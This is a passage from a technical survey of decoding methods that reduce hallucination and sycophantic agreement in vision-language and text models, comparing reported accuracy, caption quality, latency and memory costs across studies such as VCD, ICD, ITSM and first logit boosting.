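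Correct hints can help a model. In experiments by Pi and colleagues on parts of MME, a tentative correct opinion raised InternVL2-8B's score from 690 to 775, while a wrong one lowered it to 457. A method that always returned the model to its neutral answer would prevent the drop but also lose the gain. Fine-tuning can have the same problem. When Pi and colleagues trained a model only to resist misleading opinions, it also became less likely to correct its own mistakes. They then trained models to describe the picture and judge whether the user's remark was misleading or corrective before answering, which reduced false agreement without making the models as resistant to correction.

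A useful test of claim contrast would therefore start from questions that the model gets wrong and add a correct hint. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on text models with 1,000 wrong answers. Models trained with the paper's method accepted the correct hint in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. The paper also reports that models trained simply to distrust users could reject true information. A test that includes questions the model already answers correctly can hide this problem, because the model doesn't need the hint on those questions.

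### What rewording costs in text models

The rewording step is older than ITSM. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a text model rewrite its input to remove the irrelevant or misleading parts and then answer from the rewritten version alone, without any subtraction.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, measured what this method costs when the added text is worth using. They took 182 questions that Qwen3.5-9B had answered correctly without any added text, and attached either a user's opinion, a passage or both. In their test, the model was supposed to ignore unsupported opinions but follow the passages. The table gives percentages:

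| Method | Follows false opinions | Right answers with correct opinions | Follows passages that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 24.5 | 97.3 | 50.5 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 9.3 | 92.9 | 31.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 42.6 | 96.2 | 53.8 |
| Reduced attention to opinions | 6.0 | 97.8 | 60.2 |

Rewriting cut false agreement by more than half but also removed useful information. The drop with correct opinions was only eight questions, but the drop in the use of passages was much larger. A rewriter that can't check the facts may remove a relevant statement along with a misleading one.

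Context-aware decoding is a contrastive method designed to make models rely more on the text in their prompt. It made false agreement much more common, which fits the additive model's prediction that contrastive decoding amplifies whatever the contrast pass lacks.

The method He and colleagues propose has the model identify the user's opinion and the relevant information in the prompt, then reduces its attention to the opinion and increases its attention to the information. Suppressing the opinion completely lowered false agreement to 1.9%, but also lowered accuracy when the opinion was correct to 92.9%, the same accuracy as rewriting. Leaving the opinion some influence avoided that loss. As in the dog examples, partial removal worked better than full removal, and claim contrast goes beyond full removal.

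### Claim contrast in text models

Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applied the same formula to text models. They use the term "fawning hallucination" for a false answer that a model gives to fit the view in its prompt. They set α to 1 and β to 0.2, so the subtraction was ten times as strong as in LQCD.

In one task, the model classified reviews as positive or negative. Some prompts added a plain opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive." Others listed invented or distorted details from the review and asked whether these supported the wrong conclusion. A plain opinion lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews from 93.3% to 36.0%, and claim contrast raised it back to 91.8%.

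Invented details were harder to correct. On Yelp reviews, they lowered the same model's accuracy from 97.3% to 57.1%. The neutral prompt alone raised it to 75.6% and claim contrast raised it to 76.7%, so the rewording again produced more than nine tenths of the gain, even with a much stronger subtraction. Recovery was partial because Shangguan and colleagues told the rewriter to keep the question's premise as far as possible and change only the question itself. The invented details could therefore remain in both passes, where the subtraction can't remove them. For Llama-3-70B on film reviews, claim contrast slightly worsened the damage from invented details, lowering accuracy from 87.3% to 85.6%.

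The subtraction may have had a larger effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Shangguan and colleagues put "It is said that" and a wrong answer before each question. Llama-2-7B scored the best answer highest on 34.6% of the original questions. That share was 27.8% with a wrong answer in front and 39.9% with claim contrast. This measure compares the scores of fixed answers, so sampling can't explain the 5-point gain over the original questions.

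But the added statement was always a wrong answer. Subtracting the scores it produces lowers the score of that wrong answer, so the test again rewards moving away from whatever the prompt claims. If the added statement were true, the same subtraction could lower the score of the right answer, but Shangguan and colleagues did not test true statements.

### Questions that presuppose the claim

Zhao and colleagues showed that MM-Vet's "why" questions mislead models, but they give no results for ITSM on them. These questions would have been the hardest test of the rewriting. A rewriter can turn "Why are there five ducks in the image?" into "How many ducks are there?" without knowing the right number. But if the user asks what logo is on the batter's cap, and the batter has no cap, the rewriter would have to ask whether there is a cap without seeing the picture. If the neutral question still assumes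 there is one, both passes contain the false premise.

Recent models still have trouble with such questions. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked five models about absent objects that would have suited the scene. Some questions asked neutrally whether the object was there, and others asked about one of its attributes, such as its colour. On the set built from COCO's own object labels, the models gave the right response at these rates, in percent:

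| Model | Neutral question | Question that presupposes the object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 64.8 |

The first column roughly indicates what an ideal rewording could achieve if it began with a question about whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5 would improve greatly but would still answer that almost half of the absent objects were present. Khayatan and colleagues reduced these errors by fine-tuning models to prefer answers that fit the image.

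### Describing the image before using the claim

Later multimodal methods do not seem to subtract leading-prompt scores from neutral-prompt scores. Some newer methods instead separate the image from the claim in stages.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, have the model summarize the medical evidence, leaving out the user's pressure, and then answer from that summary. This is a weaker separation than rewriting the prompt, because the user's words remain earlier in the sequence. GPT-4o kept 69.4% of its correct answers under pressure with this method, compared with 57.1% when the prompt only told it to act as an expert. The medical model MedDR did worse with the summary, keeping 34.7% compared with 57.8%. The test covered only answers that were right before the pressure, so it couldn't show whether the method also blocked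 useful corrections.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested a stricter separation on 499 pictures of strange scenes. Each picture came with a false sentence that described what one would normally expect. In one condition, the model received the picture and the sentence together. In another, it described the picture without the sentence, and the researchers scored this description as the answer. In a third, a second call compared the description with the sentence before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent:

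| Model | Picture and false sentence together | Description without the sentence | Description first, then the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 68.0 |

Withholding the false sentence helped only GPT-5.1, and the other five models did worse without it. Lai and Huang suggest that even false text can direct a model to the relevant part of the scene. Some of the difference may also come from scoring a general description as if it were a direct answer. GPT-5.1's result also depends heavily on how the false sentence is worded. It scored 68% with the picture and sentence together on a subset of 100 pictures for which GPT-4o, instead of Gemini, wrote the false sentences.

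Using the sentence after the description did better than using the description alone for all six models, and better than giving both together for five. The second prompt told the model to prefer the description when it was confident in it, but allowed it to rely on the sentence when the relevant detail wasn't visible. In the example of the dog behind the bush, that rule would let the model accept the user's correct hint, whereas claim contrast would count the hint as evidence against the dog.

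## What contrastive decoding costs in fluency and time

Describing the picture before using the user's sentence takes a second call to the model. Contrastive decoding also needs extra computation, usually a second pass through the model for every word of the answer. It can make the writing worse, because the scores it subtracts reflect the model's grammar and common sense as well as its mistakes.

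### How the subtraction can spoil a sentence

In the contrast pass, the model receives a noised picture but still predicts "of" after "in front". Contrastive decoding makes such a word less likely only if the contrast pass gives it a higher probability than the main pass does. This can happen with stock phrases and at the ends of sentences, because a model with little visual evidence may rely more on familiar patterns.

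Suppose a model has written "A dog is sitting on a bench" and can either end the sentence or continue with the word "with". Some invented logits show the effect:

| Token | Main pass | Contrast pass | Combined score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| with | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

When tokens are sampled, ordinary decoding ends the sentence 73% of the time and VCD ends it 45%. Adding "with" instead is grammatical, but the model then has to name something that is with the dog, and the picture may contain nothing suitable.

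The plausibility filter allows this because "with" is 37% as probable as the full stop in the main pass, above the default limit of 10%. The filter does stop worse errors. For example, after "in front", the main pass gives "of" nearly all the probability, so the filter removes every other token. But it tests one token at a time, so a series of individually acceptable choices can still move a sentence away from normal wording.

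Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, tested the same filter on a method that disturbs grammar more obviously. Their method adds a fraction of the logits for a caption's first token to the logits of every later token. The first token is usually "The", and without the filter the method sometimes put a stray "The" in the middle of a sentence. With the filter at β = 0.1, this did not happen in any of about 1,000 captions. The filter therefore seems good at removing words that don't fit the grammar at all.

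### Lower caption scores

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, measured a loss in caption quality. (The same three researchers wrote *The Mirage of Performance Gains*.) They asked two LLaVA-1.5 models for one-sentence captions of pictures from NoCaps, a collection with many objects that COCO's captions don't cover. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption's words and short phrases with those in captions that people wrote for the same picture, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. They also tested the models on ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions. All the results come from greedy decoding:

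| Model | Decoding | NoCaps (CIDEr) | ScienceQA (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 78.7 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | 65.7 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ICD | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Ordinary | 82.6 | 71.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VCD | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | ICD | 60.3 | 69.2 |

VCD lowered the caption score by about 17% for both models, and ICD lowered it by 21% for one and 27% for the other. The paper's text gives VCD's loss as 18%, 19% and 45% in different places, but none of these matches its results table.

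Yin and colleagues attribute the loss to less coherent and less accurate text. CIDEr can't separate the two, because a caption in perfect English still scores badly if it names the wrong objects or is longer or more detailed than the captions people wrote. The published examples of VCD's longer descriptions show more content errors than grammatical ones. One description of a painted dog contains the clumsy phrase "three smaller figures or figures in the background". Another reads smoothly but describes apples, oranges, bananas and grapes in a picture where ordinary decoding described halved passion fruit.

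Giving the image more influence doesn't have to lower the caption score. Visual amplification fusion (VAF), proposed by Yin and colleagues, needs no contrast pass. In the model's middle layers, it strengthens attention to the image and weakens attention to the system prompt, the standard text before the user's question. It changes only the half of the attention heads (parallel units that each set their own attention weights) that already attend most to the image. With VAF, the two models scored 78.8 and 82.3 on NoCaps, almost the same as with ordinary decoding. Applying the changes to every head in those layers lowered the scores to 76.4 and 81.1, so too much emphasis on the image can also make captions worse.

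### Other benchmarks and what they measure

The ScienceQA losses are in accuracy, not fluency, because the model answers with a single letter. Accuracy doesn't fall on every general benchmark. In the multiple-choice tests by Roh and colleagues, ICD lowered the average accuracy of five newer models, but VCD raised it. On MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 76.5% with greedy decoding, 78.1% with VCD and 72.9% with ICD. The evidence that contrastive decoding lowers general accuracy is therefore more consistent for ICD than for VCD.

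VCD did not lower the quality of open-ended answers in a test by Ha and colleagues either. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on ConvBench, a set of three-turn conversations about pictures, with GPT-4V as the judge. VCD raised the model's win rate from 13.2% to 15.4% in the first turn and from 10.3% to 11.1% in the third, with no change in the second. The model sampled these answers, so the plausibility filter alone may have improved them by removing unlikely words. The NoCaps captions came from greedy decoding, which avoids unlikely words even without the filter, so VCD had no such advantage there.

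Human ratings of coherence would measure fluency most directly. Li and colleagues used them for the original text-only method, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Ha and colleagues collected them. POPE and multiple-choice tests measure only whether the answer is right, and CHAIR checks only which objects a caption mentions.

Even a grade for style can partly measure accuracy. Ha and colleagues had GPT-4V grade captions for "expression diversity", meaning varied and natural wording. Their method raised this grade from 5.36 to 6.34 out of 10, although it raised the share of sentences that began with "The" from 67% to 89%. In a published example, GPT-4V justified a low diversity grade partly by saying that the caption contained too many hallucinations.

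### More descriptive wording

Contrastive decoding also changes which kinds of words a model uses. In *CONCOR*, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO pictures in detail, using sampling. They counted adjectives, adverbs, numbers and expressions of position such as "next to". VCD, ICD, SID, AvisC and FuzzyCD all produced more of these words per 100 words than ordinary decoding did.

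The extra description isn't an error in itself, and some readers might prefer it. But each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so a change in style can affect which objects it mentions later.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 120 pictures for which the model's first sentence contained no invented object. After that sentence, they added one of two passages they had written. The neutral passage gave no new information about the picture. The descriptive one called the scene bright, vivid and richly detailed, with red, blue, green and yellow tones throughout, but named no new objects. The model then continued from each opening, and the researchers compared continuations of the same length.

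The share of captions with an invented object rose from 20.00% (24 captions) after the neutral opening to 31.67% (38 captions) after the descriptive one. The share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed, from 23.70% to 24.10%. The descriptive opening most likely led the model to mention more objects, both real and invented, so more captions contained at least one invented object.

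This experiment shows that descriptive wording can lead to more invented objects, but it doesn't show how much contrastive decoding contributes through such wording. The researchers wrote both openings, and the descriptive one is much denser than ordinary prose. It also lists the same four colours for every picture, which must be false for some of them. Models often build on false statements in their own earlier text, as Zhong and colleagues found with invented conversations, so part of the increase could come from the false colours rather than the descriptive style.

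### Weaker use of the image in long answers

A long answer gives these effects more time to build up, and Favero and colleagues argued that the image may also lose influence as the answer grows. Ha and colleagues tracked the probabilities of real and invented objects through long captions. With ordinary decoding, real objects became less probable and invented ones more probable. VCD, ICD and M3ID did not stop either trend, although M3ID is designed to counter them by strengthening its correction as the answer grows.

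They attribute the trend to the way these models encode word order, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. The image tokens come first, so each new word is further from them. But captions usually name the most obvious objects early and leave smaller, less certain ones for later, so the probability of real objects could fall even if attention to the image stayed the same.

First logit boosting (FLB), their own method, adds the saved logits from the first token with a weight that grows over time:

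score(y) = logit_t(y) + 0.3 · (1 − e^(−0.05t)) · logit_first(y)

t is the token's position in the answer, so the weight is 0.12 at the tenth token and 0.28 at the fiftieth. The idea is that the first token's logits still favour objects in the picture, because the model computes them right after processing the image.

With sampling, FLB lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a hallucination from 48.9% to 31.6% on the AMBER benchmark. VCD lowered it to 43.4%, ICD to 40.6% and M3ID to 48.4%. Most of FLB's gain came from boosting the word "The". In a separate comparison, boosting only that token lowered the share from 48.8% to 29.9%, while boosting only nouns lowered it to 41.1%. A sentence that begins with "The" usually refers back to something the caption has already mentioned, so it is less likely to introduce a new object. Hallucinated objects made up 2.0% of the words after "the",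 compared with 10.5% after "a".

This is the opposite of the effect in *CONCOR*, where richer description led to more invented objects. In both cases, the hallucination rate changed with the wording while the visual evidence stayed the same. A lower rate of invented objects can therefore come from plainer or more repetitive writing.

With greedy decoding, 32.4% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucination. VCD raised this to 38.0%, and FLB lowered it to 25.2%. FLB's captions covered slightly fewer of the real objects, 48.8% compared with 50.5%.

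### Counting the extra computation

A model first processes the whole prompt, including the image tokens, in one parallel step. LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture as 576 tokens, so with a short question the image accounts for most of this work. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. It doesn't reprocess the earlier tokens, because it keeps their intermediate results in a key-value cache.

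A contrast pass goes through both stages and needs a cache of its own, because its image or prompt is different. The amount of extra work depends on what the contrast pass receives:

| Method | Extra work on the prompt | Extra work for each later token |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | encode a noised image and process the full prompt again | one pass |
| ICD | process the full prompt again with the prefix | one pass |
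| M3ID | process the text without the image | one pass with a smaller cache |
| BUZZY | process the text without the image | none, because the answer is one letter |
| SID | process the prompt again with most image tokens removed after the early layers | one pass with a smaller cache |
| ITSM | write a neutral question, then process both versions | one pass |

In the version of SID that Chen and colleagues ran, the contrast pass for LLaVA kept 100 of the 576 image tokens after the second layer. For a 32-layer model and a prompt with 64 text tokens, this pass does about 30% of the token-by-token work of a full pass. The reduction is much smaller for InstructBLIP, whose language model receives only 32 image tokens. Selecting the tokens again for every new word also takes some time.

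Roh and colleagues estimate the cost of processing the prompt from the attention computation, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. With L_text text tokens and L_image image tokens, the cost is proportional to

- (L_text + L_image)² for ordinary decoding
- 2 · (L_text + L_image)² for VCD and ICD
- (L_text + L_image)² + L_text² for BUZZY

With 64 text tokens and 576 image tokens, VCD's second pass would add 100% to the computation of ordinary decoding. The text-only pass would add 1% to the attention computation that grows with the square of the number of tokens, and 10% to much of the rest, which grows in direct proportion. It would save less time than these percentages suggest, because each pass takes at least as long as the GPU needs to read the model's weights from memory.

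Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, replace the second pass with a small classifier. The classifier uses information from the main pass, such as each layer's predictions and the attention to the image, to estimate the probability that a candidate token is a hallucination. Efficient contrastive decoding (ECD) then subtracts the logarithm of that probability instead of a second set of scores.

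ECD requires training a classifier, but not the vision-language model. Fieback and colleagues trained the classifier on the models' descriptions of COCO pictures, using COCO's object labels to mark the hallucinations. On AMBER, which has many objects that COCO doesn't label, ECD still lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 45.6% to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for VCD. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned hardly changed, from 52.0% with ordinary decoding to 51.2% with ECD.

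### Measured times

The table gives the average time per answer in seconds. The first four rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the last is an average over the models that Roh and colleagues tested. Yin and colleagues used one A800 GPU, and the other two teams used an A100:

| Study | Type of answer | Ordinary | VCD | ICD | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | "Yes" or "No" | 0.11 | 0.21 | – | – |
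| Yin and colleagues | one-sentence caption | 0.49 | 1.06 | – | – |
| Fieback and colleagues | POPE answer | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 (ECD) |
| Fieback and colleagues | COCO caption | 2.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 (ECD) |
| Roh and colleagues | one letter | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 (BUZZY) |

VCD took between 1.9 and 2.2 times as long as ordinary decoding in every row. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Yin and colleagues measured ratios of 2.3 for yes-or-no answers and 2.4 for captions. A ratio above two suggests that the subtraction and filtering also take time, or that the code is inefficient. VCD might also write longer sentences in captions.

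Absolute times aren't comparable between studies. POPE answers took six times as long in Fieback and colleagues' tests as in Yin and colleagues', even though both used the same model and similar GPUs. Answer length may be one reason, since Yin and colleagues told the model to answer only "yes" or "no".

ICD was usually somewhat faster than VCD. The gap was widest for MiniGPT-4, which took 1.3 seconds per POPE question with ordinary decoding, 1.6 with ICD and 2.6 with VCD. ICD uses the same picture in both passes, so it can run the vision encoder once, whereas VCD must also encode the noised copy. This could explain the gap, but the published timings don't show how long each stage took.

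ECD added almost no time to LLaVA's short answers but made its COCO captions take 33% longer, because the classifier has to run for every word. It still took about a third less time than VCD.

BUZZY's reported time saving of "over 28%" is relative to ICD, the faster of the two older methods. BUZZY took 36% longer than greedy decoding, far more than the 1% estimated from the attention formula for a prompt like the one above.

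Leaving out the image probably saves much less time in long answers. When a model generates one token at a time, it spends most of the time reading its weights from memory, and a text-only pass reads the same weights as a pass with an image. Measurements by Ha and colleagues support this. They timed long AMBER captions per token, which removes the effect of caption length, and found that VCD, ICD and M3ID all ran at about half the normal speed, even though M3ID's contrast pass contains no image tokens. FLB ran at nearly the normal speed because it needs only one pass, as did VAF in tests by Yin and colleagues.

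### Why "twice the cost" and "20% slower" can both be true

Zhao and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown for ITSM, which also needs two passes. They processed four questions at a time on A100 GPUs:

| Model | Ordinary (ms per question) | ITSM (ms per question) | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 65 | 79 | 21% |
| CogVLM2 | 70 | 96 | 37.1% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 60 | 72 | 19.5% |
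| LLaVA-NeXT | 68 | 83 | 22.5% |

Batching, which means running several inputs through the model together, partly explains why contrastive decoding can make the user wait only slightly longer even though it doubles the computation. During word-by-word generation, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights and has computing power to spare. If the main pass and the contrast pass run together, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for both.

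Batching helps less with the prompt, because hundreds of image tokens can already keep the GPU busy. Suppose processing the prompt takes 60 milliseconds and produces the first token, and each later token takes 20 milliseconds. If the two passes run together, suppose the prompt takes 120 milliseconds and each later token takes 22:

| Answer | Ordinary | Passes run one after the other | Passes run together |
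|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 60 ms | 120 ms | 120 ms |
| 50 tokens | 1,040 ms | 2,080 ms | 1,198 ms |

The same method takes twice as long for the longer answer if the passes run separately, but only 15% longer if they are batched. Batching makes no difference for the one-token answer in this example.

The time saving also depends on spare GPU capacity. If a company already fills its GPUs with questions from many users, each contrast pass takes the place of another user's question. The method could then halve the number of questions the company can answer per hour, even if a single user on an idle machine would hardly notice a delay.

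ITSM may also need less computation than VCD because both of its passes use the same picture, so the vision encoder needs to run only once. If the picture comes before the question in the sequence, the two passes could also share the cached results for the image tokens. VCD can't reuse image computations this way because its two pictures differ.

However, the ITSM timings warrant caution. Zhao and colleagues don't say how long the answers were or whether the times include rewriting the question. A rewrite of ten or more words takes many generation steps, so it could easily take longer than a yes-or-no answer, which takes one. ITSM adds only 14 milliseconds for Qwen-VL, which leaves little time for a rewrite. Ordinary decoding also took almost the same time for the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as for Qwen-VL, which is about a fifth of the size. This suggests that something other than the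 language model's computation accounted for much of the measured time. The paper's text also gives the longest ITSM time as 116 milliseconds, but the table gives 96, which matches the reported slowdown.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small separate model for the rewriting and a quick check that skips the second pass when the question is already neutral. Both should help, but the check would have to recognize leading questions reliably, because any it missed would get no protection.

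The same slowdown gives different percentages depending on whether it is measured in speed or time. Yin and colleagues describe VCD as cutting speed by 50%, which is a 100% increase in time. The "20% slower" reported for ITSM is a 20% increase in time, so VCD's slowdown is much larger.

### Memory

Memory use rises much less than computing time, because both passes use the same copy of the model's weights. In Yin and colleagues' POPE test, VCD raised memory use by 8% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model (from 14.5 to 15.7 gigabytes) and by 4% for the larger one (from 26.7 to 27.8). For ITSM, Zhao and colleagues report increases of 2.1% to 3.1%.

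The second cache accounts for part of the increase. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, each token takes up about half a megabyte of cache at 16-bit precision, so a 640-token prompt needs about 320 megabytes. That is roughly a quarter of the 1.2 gigabytes that VCD added, and temporary working memory may account for the rest. If a system handles 32 such prompts at once, the second set of caches would take up about 10 gigabytes, leaving less room for other users' questions.

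### Access to the model's scores

All of these methods need the model's scores for candidate tokens, but many commercial services return only the finished text. Roh and colleagues note that BUZZY can't run on such services, even though it needs scores only for the answer letters. Usually, only the company that operates a closed model can apply contrastive decoding to it.

Some services return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. This can be enough for a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, because the subtraction works equally well with log-probabilities. A customer could send the question once with the real image and once with a noised image or none, then subtract the second set of log-probabilities from the first. The method fails if either list is missing one of the possible answers.

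Longer answers are much harder to handle this way. After each token, the customer would have to send two new requests with the same partial answer, so a 100-token caption would take about 200 requests. The service would also have to let the model continue from that exact text. SID, AvisC, ECD and VAF are even harder to use through such a service because they also read or change the model's internal attention, which in practice requires running the model oneself.

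ITSM is a partial exception. Its subtraction needs token scores, but any customer can have a language model reword a leading question neutrally and send only that version. This takes one rewrite and one answer, with no contrast pass, and should keep most of the benefit that Zhao and colleagues measured.
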